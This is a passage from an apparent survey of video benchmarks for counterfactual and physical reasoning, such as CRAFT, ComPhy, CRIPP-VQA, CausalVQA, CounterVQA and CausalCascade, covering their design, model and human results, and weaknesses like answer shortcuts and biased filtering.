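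### CRAFT: cause, enable and prevent

*CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020) has 57,524 questions about 9,917 ten-second videos. The videos show two-dimensional scenes, in 20 layouts, where small shapes fall, slide down ramps and sometimes land in a basket. For every video, the researchers reran the simulator once for each moving object, with that object missing.

Some questions resemble CLEVRER's, such as "How many objects fall to the ground if the small yellow box is removed?" Others ask whether a shape would enter the basket if any one of the other objects were missing, which requires a separate run with each of those objects removed.

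The causal questions use causal verbs, as in "Does the small brown sphere cause the tiny yellow box to enter the basket?" The answer depends on what happens in the observed run, what happens without the sphere, and whether the box was moving at the start. Ates and colleagues treat a starting velocity as a sign that the box "intends" to reach the basket.

| Verb | Was the box moving at the start? | With the sphere | Without the sphere |
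|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | No | Enters the basket | Doesn't enter |
| Enable | Yes | Enters the basket | Doesn't enter |
| Prevent | Yes | Doesn't enter | Enters the basket |

All three test for "whether" causation in Gerstenberg's sense, unlike CLEVRER's rule for "responsible for". "Cause" and "enable" have the same pattern of outcomes and differ only in how the box started.

In an early version, people did badly on some counterfactual questions because a slight change to the scene led to a very different outcome. So the researchers nudged every moving object slightly, reran the simulations and dropped any question whose answer changed. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it removes the cases that most need an accurate simulation.

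The test has an easy version, with layouts that also appear in training, and a hard version with new ones. These are the results for the hard version, in per cent:

| Predictor | Causal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer of the right type | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| Network that reads only the question | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Best video network in each column | 51.9 | 55.1 |
| BERT, reading a list of the observed events | 66.3 | 79.3 |
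| People (on a sample of questions) | 71.3 | 83.1 |

On familiar layouts, the best video network reached 61.4% on counterfactual questions, compared with 53.1% for a network given only the question. On new layouts, no video network did better than a network without the video, so what the best one had learned about ramps and baskets evidently didn't transfer.

BERT, a language model trained on CRAFT, did far better when given a correct written list of collisions and basket entries. The list covers only the observed run and gives no positions or speeds, so BERT couldn't have used it to simulate where anything would go. Yet it scored within four points of people on counterfactual questions. Much of CRAFT seems to be answerable by working out which observed events removing an object would not affect.

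### GPT-4 as a stand-in for the simulator

Ishay and colleagues tested that idea more directly. They couldn't find a public simulator for CRAFT, so they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the written event lists and asked the counterfactual questions. In one list, a large cyan circle hits a small yellow circle twice, and a small purple triangle enters the basket. The question is whether the triangle would still end up in the basket without the cyan circle. It should, because no recorded collision connects the triangle to the cyan circle.

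They then added CRCG's rule for reusing observed outcomes. It settled 1,128 of 3,489 questions (32%), and they kept the language model's answers for the rest. In CLEVRER, the rule settled about twice that share of answer options.

| System | All questions, easy / hard | Settled questions, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% / 52.5% | 57.6% / 54.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with CRCG | 65.3% / 68.5% | 98.0% / 99.0% |
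| GPT-4 | 77.9% / 81.2% | 92.6% / 92.1% |
| GPT-4 with CRCG | 79.7% / 83.6% | 98.0% / 99.0% |

GPT-4 gained little from the rule because it already got most of the settled questions right. Its overall score implies that it answered about 71% of the rest correctly on the easy version. That is respectable for a model without coordinates, but hard to interpret without knowing how often the observed outcome was also the right answer.

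GPT-3.5 struggled partly because of the wording. When Ishay and colleagues rewrote the settled questions to ask what did happen, instead of what would happen after a removal, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the easy version rose from 57.6% to 91.6%. The event lists hadn't changed, so GPT-3.5 could usually find the answer in them but often failed to infer that the removal made no difference.

### ComPhy: inferring mass and charge from other videos

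CRAFT's questions don't depend on hidden properties, but *COMPHY* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2022) is built around two of them, mass and charge. Each object is either light or heavy, with heavy objects having five times the mass of light ones, and has a positive charge, a negative charge or none. An object's appearance gives no clue to either property, because the same red cube may be heavy in one set of videos and light in the next.

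Each set has a five-second target video with three to five objects, plus four two-second reference videos. Each reference video shows two or three of the same objects with different starting positions and speeds, and every object in the target video appears in at least one reference video. If two objects drift apart without touching, a viewer can infer that they have the same kind of charge.

ComPhy has 12,000 sets and 99,844 questions, half of them counterfactual. A typical counterfactual question is "If the sphere were lighter, which event would not happen?" ComPhy excludes counterfactual questions about objects that don't interact with anything, to avoid a weakness of CLEVRER.

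Their model, CPL (Compositional Physics Learner), works in four stages:

1. A detector finds the objects in all five videos and records their paths.
2. A graph network reads the paths in each video. It labels each object light or heavy, and each pair as having the same charge, opposite charges or no electric interaction. CPL then merges the results from the five videos by matching objects that look alike.
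3. A second graph network predicts motion from recent positions, the mass labels and the charge relations. For a counterfactual question, CPL takes the first three frames of the target video, changes the relevant label and rolls the scene forward.
4. A program like NS-DR's looks up the answer in the predicted motion.

CPL doesn't need to determine which charges are positive, because reversing every charge would leave the motion unchanged. Its property network, trained on correct labels, got about 90% of masses and 91% of charge relations right. A version given only the target video got 59% and 70%, so the reference videos supply necessary evidence.

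The table compares CPL with other methods. "NS-DR+" is a version of NS-DR that receives the true properties but whose dynamics model ignores them.

| Method | Predictive, per question | Counterfactual, per option | Counterfactual, per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 22.6% | 49.7% | 9.1% |
| Question only | 28.7% | 55.7% | 12.5% |
| Aloe, target video only | 35.2% | 65.4% | 20.8% |
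| Aloe, with reference videos | 37.1% | 67.9% | 22.2% |
| NS-DR+ | 50.8% | 61.1% | 16.6% |
| CPL, inferred properties | 56.4% | 68.3% | 29.1% |
| CPL, true properties | 74.0% | 74.0% | 35.3% |
| People | 75.9% | 80.0% | 52.9% |

CPL scored about 6 points lower on counterfactual questions and 18 points lower on predictive ones when it had to infer the properties. These figures are upper estimates of the effect of inferring properties, because the version given the true properties also received correct visual labels. Even that version answered only about a third of counterfactual questions correctly, and Chen and colleagues conclude that predicting motion is the main bottleneck. Counterfactual rollouts are longer than predictive ones, so errors have more time to grow, as with NS-DR on CLEVRER.

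Aloe gained only 1.4 points from the reference videos. It had apparently learned to answer from the target video and the question, without inferring which object was heavy.

### What ComPhy's questions give away

*Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping group, points out that counterfactual questions contain facts about the observed run. For example, "If the purple object were heavier" implies that the purple object is not heavy. The researchers used such implications to help train a new model, PCR (Physical Concept Reasoner), which learns about mass and charge from questions and answers instead of property labels. Using the implications raised PCR's accuracy from 81% to 87% on mass and from 45% to 68% on charge.

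The implications also make some questions much easier than they look. A set has at most one heavy object, so a question about what would happen if the sphere were lighter reveals that the sphere is heavy and everything else is light. In the altered run, all the objects are light, and a simulator that ignored mass would predict their collisions correctly. A set also has at most one pair of charged objects, so if one of them loses its charge, no electric forces remain. These questions don't require a model to infer the property they change, although the scene may have other hidden properties. Questions that make an object heavier are a better test, because a model still has to find out whether another object is heavy.

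PCR answered 29.0% of counterfactual questions correctly, almost the same as CPL, although it identified charges much less accurately. This fits with CPL's small improvement when it was given the true properties. Although ComPhy was designed to test property inference, its counterfactual score depends mostly on other factors.

*Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) raises a similar doubt about ComPhy's factual questions. It describes a system that stores a video as a graph of events and applies rules written by hand. The system doesn't infer mass or charge, yet it beat PCR on the factual questions. Some of those questions ask about mass and charge, so the system must have made up for them on the others.

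The 2024 paper also added two harder test sets. One has household objects such as mugs and chairs against realistic backgrounds. PCR got 32.8% of its counterfactual questions right, GPT-4o-mini 30.7%, random answers 24.0% and people 78.9%. The other has 492 real slow-motion videos, with magnets in place of electric charges. PCR scored 36.5% there, compared with 32.2% for a network that read only the questions and 88.9% for people. The answers come from human annotation, and there were only 134 counterfactual questions in total.

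On the original ComPhy, GPT-4V scored 8.9% and an early Gemini model 6.3%, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues describe giving the models only frames from the target video. Without the reference videos, the models lacked most of the evidence about mass and charge, so these scores are weak evidence of whether they could have inferred either property. Much stronger models have also come out since.

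### CRIPP-VQA: replacing and adding objects

*CRIPP-VQA* (Patel, Gokhale and colleagues, 2022) has 5,000 simulated videos for training and ordinary testing, and about 2,000 more with unfamiliar physics. Each video shows five or six cubes and spheres, one of which starts moving and sets off a chain of collisions. The training set has 41,761 counterfactual questions, of which 9,603 are about removing an object, 5,142 about replacing one and 27,016 about adding one. One such question might be which collisions would happen if a purple cube stood to the left of the teal sphere.

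Objects have a mass of 2 or 14. By the formula for a head-on elastic collision, a heavy object sends a light one off at 1.75 times the heavy object's initial speed, while a light object sends a heavy one off at a quarter of the light object's initial speed. The videos have about 4.0 collisions on average when the first is a heavy object hitting a light one, and 1.8 when it is a light object hitting a heavy one.

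However, mass is only partly hidden in CRIPP-VQA, because each combination of shape, colour and texture always has the same mass. Every teal aluminium cube, for example, has a mass of 2. There are only 12 combinations, so a model can memorise their masses during training instead of inferring them from the video. ComPhy rejected this kind of arrangement for that reason. But CRIPP-VQA needs something like it, because a newly added object hasn't collided with anything, and its appearance may be the only clue to its mass.

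The benchmark also has planning questions, in which a model must remove, replace or add an object to create or prevent a given collision. The researchers check the choice by rerunning the simulator, so any action that works counts as correct.

Aloe initially scored near chance because its object finder failed on shadows and textures. Patel and colleagues replaced that part and added word features from BERT, which gave the best results of the models they tested:

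| Question type | Question only, per option | Improved Aloe, per option | Improved Aloe, per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 54.7% | 65.5% | 33.6% |
| Replace | 50.5% | 56.8% | 22.1% |
| Add | 51.6% | 67.4% | 39.7% |

Six people got 78.9% on a small sample of counterfactual questions. On planning, they scored 58.9% and the improved Aloe 32.6%.

Replacement was the hardest change for the model. It combines a removal with an addition, and the new object may have a different mass. Replacement questions were also the rarest type in training, with less than a fifth as many as addition questions, so the low score can't be attributed to physics alone.

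The high score on additions is misleading. The model mostly predicted that nothing would collide, so it correctly judged 79.5% of the collisions that wouldn't happen but only 46.4% of those that would.

For removals, it correctly identified 90.5% of first collisions and 62.5% of later ones. Patel and colleagues attribute the drop to mass, because the outcome of one collision determines what happens next. That is plausible, but later collisions would be harder to predict even if all the masses were equal, as small errors in angle and speed accumulate.

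### Unfamiliar masses, friction and speeds

Patel and colleagues then tested the trained models on videos with one physical difference from the training set:

- Some objects have a mass of 8.
- The surface has no friction.
- The first object moves at a speed of 18 instead of 14.
- Two objects are moving at the start instead of one.

For most models, per-option accuracy fell close to chance (50%). It fell most on questions about removals, especially without friction or at the higher speed. On questions about replacements, the improved Aloe was least accurate with two moving objects.

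The speed result is particularly informative because speed is visible, and a model could measure it from two frames. Every training video began at the same speed, so the model may have learned which arrangements of objects lead to which collisions without learning how speed affects them.

Accuracy on additions hardly changed, but this is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that usually answers "no collision" will give much the same answers whatever the physics. Planning scores rose in some of the new settings, but so did the scores of simple baselines, which suggests that some of those tests were probably easier.

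The mass test also has a flaw when a question adds or substitutes an object. If that object has the new mass of 8 and doesn't appear in the video, even a perfect reasoner would have to guess its mass. According to Melnik and colleagues, nobody had proposed another method for CRIPP-VQA by late 2023.

### Physion++: the same inference without a counterfactual

*Physion++* separates inferring hidden properties from imagining a change. Its videos first show objects interacting in a way that reveals their mass, friction, elasticity or softness. In many videos, a curtain then hides the scene while the simulator rearranges the objects. The curtain opens, the objects start to move, and the model has to predict whether the red object will hit the yellow one.

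This requires the first and third of Pearl's steps, abduction and prediction. The video shows the new starting state, so a model doesn't have to construct an altered scene. The task is like the tests in Physics 101 that show the same object on another ramp, except that the simulator keeps the hidden properties exactly the same.

The test videos come in pairs that look identical in the frame where the prediction part begins but have different outcomes because their hidden properties differ. A model that relied only on that frame would get exactly one video in each pair right. None of the three question-answering benchmarks has this safeguard.

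The researchers tested video models with and without the footage that reveals the properties:

| Model | With the footage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aloe | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| SlotFormer | 56.7% | 56.2% |
| DPI-Net, with true 3D positions | 60.2% | 57.5% |

The footage made almost no difference to Aloe or SlotFormer, so these models weren't using it to infer properties. DPI-Net improved mainly on mass, where its score rose from 60.1% to 75.9%. The researchers suggest that it had learned to infer mass, but they also list the true hidden properties among its inputs, in which case it would not have needed to infer them.

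People scored only about 60%, partly because the researchers deliberately kept trials that most people got wrong.

More recent systems have reached about the same level. Yang and colleagues report 59.6% for their simulator-building agent PhysMind and 58.1% for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash, the model inside PhysMind, scored 51.6% when reasoning in text without the simulator. The simulator helped most with collisions that depended on friction (17 points) or mass (11 points) and slightly lowered the score for objects sliding off a platform. The overall gain of 8 points was far smaller than on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, probably because the hidden properties are harder to infer.

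### Changing gravity

Counterfactual questions can also change a law of physics rather than an object. *NewtPhys* (2026) includes questions about scenes with moved objects, resized objects or gravity ten times weaker. Vision-language models did at least as well on questions about moved or resized objects as on questions about the scene as filmed, but they did worse on questions about weaker gravity. The researchers suggest that such conditions were rare in the models' training data.

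This doesn't necessarily mean they can reason about moved and resized objects. In a separate check on the benchmark's ordinary questions, the researchers masked the object each question was about, and 12 of 31 video models scored higher. Some answers evidently come from general knowledge and hints in the question.

*InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) argues that counterfactual benchmarks in general don't check whether a model relied on the observed event or on memorised physical laws. Its test scenes break familiar laws, and the model has to infer the new ones from a few demonstrations. Multimodal models struggled with this and relied more on text than on visual input.

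## Counterfactual questions about everyday video

Footage of someone cooking or playing basketball has no second run in which something was changed, so somebody has to judge what would have happened. The test with real billiard balls relied on such judgments for 20 questions, and three benchmarks rely on them on a much larger scale.

Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025) checked each answer in *CausalVQA* against the choices of ordinary viewers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ComPhy, had language models work out the answers for the CounterVQA benchmark in *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, had graduate students write the answers for CausalPhys and graph the causes behind each one.

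| Benchmark | Footage | Questions | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVQA | Sports, cooking and repairs, filmed by cameras that people wear | 793, of which 89 are counterfactual | The question's writer, if viewers' most common choice agrees |
| CounterVQA | The same video collection | 3,987, all counterfactual | Language models, with people checking a sample |
| CausalPhys | Images and short clips from 11 datasets | 3,062, of which 573 are about a changed scene | Ten graduate students |

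### Writing and filtering CausalVQA

Foss and colleagues, who work at Meta's FAIR laboratory, hired 16 annotators to watch 298 videos and write five types of question:

- **Counterfactual:** what could have happened if something in the clip had gone differently.
- **Hypothetical:** what else could happen in the same situation, with only a loose link to the events shown.
- **Anticipation:** what will happen next.
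- **Planning:** which steps lead to a goal, or why someone takes a particular step.
- **Descriptive:** what the video shows.

The labels "counterfactual" and "hypothetical" are rather loose. One "counterfactual" question is whether another ball is available if the player's ball gets away, which a model can answer by detecting a second ball. One "hypothetical" question is whether enough of a drink's ingredient is left for another serving.

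The annotators wrote 3,764 questions with answers, which then went through five steps:

1. A vision-language model proposed four wrong options for each question. A text-only model, Llama 3.1 70B, improved them and removed words from the question that hinted at the answer.
2. Llama wrote a second version of each question, with the wrong options reworded and all the options in a new order.
3. Llama tried to answer both versions without the video. If it got both right, the researchers dropped the question. This removed about 39% of them.
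4. Two reviewers checked each version for problems, such as a wrong answer or one that was easy to guess without watching. This removed 53% of what was left.
5. Fifteen people answered each version. The researchers dropped about 14% of the questions because the most common choice differed from the official answer.

About a quarter of the original questions survived, with 793 going into the test and 100 easy ones into a practice set.

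A model gets credit for a question only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that guesses at random among five options gets a given version right 20% of the time and both right 4% of the time. This paired scoring penalises lucky guesses and answers that depend on option order.

### People and models by question type

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of six models.

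| Question type | People, one version | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one version | Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | GPT-4o, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 76.6 | 61.8 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| Hypothetical | 75.9 | 66.4 | 52.2 | 34.3 |
| Anticipation | 83.5 | 57.2 | 45.2 | 37.0 |
| Planning | 84.0 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 53.9 |
| Descriptive | 90.6 | 84.2 | 76.0 | 64.6 |
| All | 84.8 | 71.6 | 61.7 | 51.0 |

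Foss and colleagues compare people with the models' paired scores, which gives a gap of 27 points on counterfactual questions. But no person saw both versions of a question, so the human figures are scores on single versions. On single-version scores, Gemini was 15 points behind people on counterfactual questions and 26 points behind on anticipation questions. On the 28 counterfactual questions that people found easy, Gemini scored 91.1% and people scored 92.8%.

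These results also predate much stronger models. The researchers tested Gemini in 2025, with its reasoning features off and only ten frames per clip. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* accepts results from newer models and keeps the correct answers private, so developers can't train on them.

### How much the video matters

The question "Would the cup have fallen if the hand had not moved?" suggests that the cup fell and that the hand had something to do with it. Cups rarely fall by themselves, so someone who hasn't seen the video can guess "no" and usually be right. The guess is wrong only in unusual cases, such as when the cup was already sliding before the hand came near it. A set of such questions tests physical reasoning only if it contains enough of these cases.

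Foss and colleagues measured how well the questions can be answered from general knowledge alone by giving them to Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, without any video. They also showed a separate group of 87 people only the last frame of each clip. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Question type | Text-only model, both versions | People, last frame | People, whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 34.8 | 69.2 | 76.6 |
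| Hypothetical | 25.4 | 71.3 | 75.9 |
| Anticipation | 18.8 | 71.6 | 83.5 |
| Planning | 28.4 | 70.8 | 84.0 |
| Descriptive | 25.0 | 73.8 | 90.6 |

The text-only model did better on counterfactual questions than on any other type. It got 31 of the 89 right in both versions, while the six video models got between 39 and 44. It got eight of the 27 hardest right, as many as Gemini did with the video. The researchers had already removed every question that Llama could answer without the video. They suspect that the two language models pick up on different hints, and that the human reviewers may have put some hints back in when they edited the questions.

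The comparison is flawed because Qwen2.5-72B is much larger than four of the six video models and may have more general knowledge. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with and without the video on CausalVQA's practice set, which covers all five question types. It answered 58% of single questions correctly with the video and 41% without it. The video therefore helped, but the model's score without it was still about 70% of its score with it.

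The last-frame result is a more serious problem for testing physical reasoning. When people saw only the last frame, which shows neither speeds nor hidden properties, they lost only about 7 points on counterfactual questions, compared with 17 on descriptive ones. Most of the counterfactual questions that people can answer therefore seem to require recognising the situation and knowing how such situations usually go, rather than abduction from the motion in the clip.

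CausalVQA's paired scoring doesn't prevent someone from getting credit for a correct answer based on general knowledge, because they will give the same answer however the options are worded.

Another benchmark, *DMC-CF* (2026), has people rate how much each counterfactual question depends on the video, using a five-point scale. The lowest rating is for questions that common sense alone can answer. Separate scores for each rating would be more informative than a single total, in which good results on questions that don't need the video can offset poor results on those that do.

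### Agreement between viewers

Viewers agreed much less on counterfactual questions than on descriptive ones, which ask what a clip showed. Foss and colleagues call a question easy if more than 87% of people chose the official answer. By this definition, 78% of the descriptive questions were easy, but only 31% of the counterfactual ones were. Another 30% of the counterfactual questions were hard, meaning that between 37% and 70% of people chose the official answer. A model marked wrong on a hard question may have given an answer that a large minority of people would also give.

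High agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, either. People did no better than chance at predicting whether objects from Physics 101 would slide down a gentler ramp, so an answer key based on their predictions would have contained many errors. People probably judge kitchens and basketball courts better than unfamiliar ramps, but a benchmark can't show this without an altered run.

The last filtering step makes it even harder to tell whether a model understands physics better than people do. Many of the questions it removed were probably badly written, but it would also remove any question whose correct answer most people find counterintuitive, and those questions are the most likely to reveal such a model.

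### CounterVQA: chains of actions

Every CounterVQA question is about whether something would still have happened if an earlier action had not. There are three levels:

- **Level 1** concerns two consecutive actions. If the cook had not poured the milk, would they still have added hot water to the mug? Yes, because the two actions are independent.
- **Level 2** concerns a chain of at least two causal links. If the cook had not opened the drawer, would they have put the cucumber in the bowl? No, because the bowl came out of the drawer.
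- **Level 3** concerns an action that never took place. If the cook had not kneaded the dough, would they still have finished the noodles? Yes, because nobody kneads any dough in the video.

The answers come from causal graphs, in which each point is an action and each link means that one action led to another. A language model ranks the possible links between actions in a video, and three more copies of the model review the top fifth. One generates an argument for each link, another checks for flaws, and the last determines whether to keep the link. A different language model then generates questions from the finished graph.

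Chen and colleagues filtered the questions by having two text-only models answer them from written descriptions of the videos, and kept only the questions that these models got right. This filter, which is almost the opposite of CausalVQA's, makes the answers more consistent. But it also ensures that a list of actions is enough to answer every question, so speeds, masses and distances hardly matter unless the description mentions them.

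People checked a sample of the links and judged 88% valid. If errors are independent, both links in a two-step chain are valid about 78% of the time, though the filter may catch some of the bad ones.

Human goals cause a further problem, because a cook who had not opened that drawer might well have found a bowl somewhere else. Pearl's procedure would leave the cook's plan to put the cucumber in a bowl unchanged, so "yes" is arguably the better answer to the Level 2 example. Simulated balls don't raise this problem because they have no goals.

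The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.0 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.6 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with CounterVQA's training method | 70.1 | 71.6 | 76.0 | 72.6 |

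The three stronger untrained models did about as well on Level 2 as on Level 1, or better, so the table doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models do much worse on long causal chains.

The lowest scores are hard to believe, because random guessing should get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. A bias towards one answer can't explain a score of 6%, since "yes" is usually right on Levels 1 and 3 and "no" on Level 2, and GPT-4o did badly on all three. The grading probably penalised something else, such as the format or the explanation. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor reasoning, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 98.2% of the time when they asked it whether an action had happened. That result makes it unlikely that the models failed to recognise the actions, but the format could still have lowered their scores.

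A model could also score well by always answering "yes". Under the instructions for writing questions, Level 1 questions must involve two actions with no causal link, which makes the answer "yes", and the answer on Level 3 is often "yes" too. Levels 1 and 3 make up 73% of the benchmark, so if the final questions follow the instructions, a model that always said "yes" could score up to 73%, slightly more than the best trained model. The trained model isn't simply answering "yes" every time, because it also got 71.6% on Level 2.

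### Transferring reasoning from text to video

CounterVQA's training method, CFGPT, starts from the observation that models reason better about events when they also have a written description. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 41.9% with video alone and 46.7% with video and annotations. The method tries to pass this advantage on to a model that has only the video:

1. A model with both the video and the annotations writes out its reasoning for each question. A second model, the student, sees only the video and learns to reproduce that reasoning and the answer.
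2. The student then writes four responses to each question. Half of each response's reward depends on how well it matches the causal graph, and half on how well it matches the video. Training makes responses more likely if they score better than the others in their group.

The first stage raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 60.1% to 69.3%, and the second raised it to 72.6%. Both the graph and the written reasoning seem to help. The final score was 66.3% when Chen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of agreement with the graph, and 65.9% when they left out the transfer from annotated video. The full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score only from 8.3% to 9.3%.

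It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better counterfactual reasoning. The same process produced both the test answers and the graphs that guide training, so a model may learn patterns specific to that process, including which sorts of question usually get a "yes". Chen and colleagues also describe their comparisons as covering the full set of questions, so it is uncertain whether they kept the training videos out of the test. Results on CausalVQA, whose answers come from people, would be a useful check.

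### CausalPhys: scoring the explanation

CausalPhys has four groups of questions: perception, anticipation, intervention and goal orientation. Tang and colleagues treat the goal orientation questions as counterfactual, but these are mostly about what someone should do, such as which way to shoot to score a goal. The intervention questions are closer to counterfactual. One is whether a defender would have blocked a ball if he could jump a metre higher, which depends on how high that particular ball was.

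Each question has a causal graph that links objects, their attributes and events. For a question about whether two identical vases can fit inside each other, the graph includes the vase and its shape, which has a narrow opening and a wider body. The model under test writes a short explanation before it answers. GPT-4o then compares the explanation with the graph and calculates three scores:

- **Entity faithfulness:** the share of the graph's objects, attributes and events that the explanation mentions.
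- **Description correctness:** the share of attributes and events that it describes correctly.
- **Relation awareness:** the share of causal links that it states.

If a graph has four entities and three relations, an explanation that mentions three of the entities and states one of the relations scores 75% for entities and 33% for relations.

GPT-4o answered 58.9% of the questions correctly. Its explanations mentioned 68.0% of the entities but only 27.6% of the causal links. The other large models had similar results. Tang and colleagues conclude that models recognise the parts of a scene but not how those parts affect each other.

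The graphs are most useful for showing what training changes. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B in three ways and tested it on 297 held-out questions. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Training | Correct answers | Entities | Descriptions | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 59.8 | 29.1 | 21.3 |
| Answers only | 67.6 | 32.5 | 26.5 | 9.1 |
| Answers and free-form explanations | 65.7 | 42.8 | 21.6 | 20.8 |
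| Answers and explanations written from the graphs | 70.7 | 59.7 | 34.9 | 25.5 |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 14 points but more than halved the share of causal links that the model stated, a drop that accuracy alone would not have shown. Tang and colleagues say the model had become a "guesser". It may also have learned to write less because it was no longer trained to explain its answers, and the GPT-4o scoring counts only links stated in the explanation.

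A good explanation doesn't prove that the model used it to reach its answer, either, as Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy found for cited evidence. The graph scores would be stronger evidence if changing a cause in the scene also changed the model's answer as the graph predicts.

Tang and colleagues tested the grading on 320 examples. A newer model, GPT-5.4, agreed well with a human grader, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This suggests that a model can compare an explanation with a graph, but it doesn't show that the graph is right. The researchers had second annotators review the questions and settled disagreements, but did not report how often annotators agreed. They also checked that the questions needed the images, but gave no score for a model that has only the text.

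### What real footage adds

Real video contains things that are hard to simulate, such as dough, bicycle chains and people who change their minds. It also tests whether a model can find the relevant objects in a cluttered kitchen, which CLEVRER's plain tabletop can't. A model can legitimately use general knowledge to answer questions about real video. For example, someone who knows how heavy a full saucepan usually is can estimate its weight without seeing it collide with anything.

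CausalVQA's anticipation questions, though, are a more convincing test of physical reasoning than its counterfactual ones. The footage usually shows what happened next, so the answers don't have to rely on opinion. The text-only model also did worst on these questions, and Gemini was furthest behind people on them.

MVPBench, another benchmark on Meta's leaderboard, pairs nearly identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers. Counterfactual questions could use the same design. For example, a model could be asked whether a cup would have fallen off a table if a hand had not been there. In one clip, the hand knocks the cup off. In the other, the cup is already sliding off as the hand passes without touching it. As with the paired videos in Physion++, a model that ignored the difference would get one of them wrong.

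## Video generators tested on pairs of scenes that differ in one thing

A video generator can predict what would happen in a changed scene by producing a video of it. Most generators take a picture and a text description and produce a video that starts from the picture. Researchers can give a generator the first frame of a scene, then the same frame with a domino missing, and compare the two videos. The videos should differ wherever the missing domino affects what happens and match everywhere else.

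These tests measure interventional reasoning, because the generator is given only the start of each scene and not the outcome of the original event. The researchers who run them usually call the pairs counterfactual.

### Scenes and changes in CausalCascade

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalCascade, the most detailed test of this kind. It has 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off another, with domino rows, seesaws, unstable stacks and balls falling through boards of pegs. In one scene, a seesaw tips and a blue ball rolls down it into a row of dominoes, while a large orange ball beyond the dominoes stays untouched.

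The researchers changed one object at a time and reran the simulator. This produced 2,832 variants: 326 with an object deleted, 747 with one moved, 290 with one resized and 1,469 with a different mass. The new masses were about 1.6 to 100 times larger or smaller than the originals.

The generator receives the first frame and a text that describes the objects' masses, friction and bounciness but not what will happen. Changing an object's mass doesn't change the first frame, so the difference appears only in the text.

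For the main comparison, Li and colleagues picked 225 pairs in which the change had a clear effect in the simulator. They chose these without looking at any generated videos, then tested nine open models.

### The Effect and Preserve scores

The scores depend on where things move. For each video, a program marks every part of the picture in which it detects motion at any time. Comparing the simulator's original and altered runs then gives three areas:

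- **Shared motion** occurs in both runs.
- **Suppressed motion** occurs only in the original run.
- **Induced motion** occurs only in the altered run.

The program finds the same three areas for the generated pair and calculates two scores:

Preserve = overlap of the shared areas / their combined area

Effect = (overlap of the suppressed areas + overlap of the induced areas) / (combined suppressed area + combined induced area)

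Suppose the picture has eight squares, and removing a domino changes the motion like this:

| | Original run | Altered run | Shared | Suppressed | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 1–6 | 1–3 and 7 | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7 |
| Generator | 1–5 | 1–4 and 8 | 1–4 | 5 | 8 |

The shared areas overlap in three of four squares, so Preserve is 0.75. The generator correctly suppressed motion in square 5, but it missed the changes in squares 4, 6 and 7 and added a wrong one in square 8. Effect is therefore 1/5, or 0.2.

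A generator that perfectly copied the original run both times, despite the missing domino, would score 0 for Effect but 0.5 for Preserve. A good Preserve score therefore means little unless the Effect score is also high.

### Results by type of change

| Change | Pairs | Effect, average of nine models | Effect, best model | Preserve, average | Preserve, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 50 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.161 | 0.251 |
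| Move | 50 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.161 | 0.288 |
| Resize | 50 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.168 | 0.304 |
| Mass | 75 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.163 | 0.268 |

Wan2.2-I2V-A14B had the best scores throughout, except that HunyuanVideo-I2V was marginally ahead on Effect for mass.

Li and colleagues conclude that the generators neither produce the right changes nor confine them to the right places. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. Effect is a harsh measure, since a ball that reacts correctly but rolls along a slightly different path may get no credit. But individual videos also show clear failures. In one pair, changing a barrel's weight should have changed which side it ended up on, but Wan2.2-I2V-A14B made it rock back and forth in nearly the same way both times. In another, a displaced domino should have stopped a chain before it reached a fork, but the dominoes beyond the fork fell anyway.

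Low Preserve scores are harder to interpret, because a generator that puts motion in the wrong place will get a low score even if its two videos agree perfectly. On the original scenes alone, the motion in Wan2.2-I2V-A14B's videos had an overlap of 0.312 with the simulator's, hardly more than its Preserve scores. Comparing the two generated videos with each other, in the areas that the change shouldn't affect, would show whether the change had affected those areas.

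The Effect scores also need a baseline. Two videos of the same unchanged scene, generated with different random seeds, would differ somewhat, and some of those differences would match the simulator's by chance. The scores for mass, which the generator can't see, are only slightly below those for visible changes, so a good part of every Effect score may be due to chance.

### Motion in the right place at the wrong time

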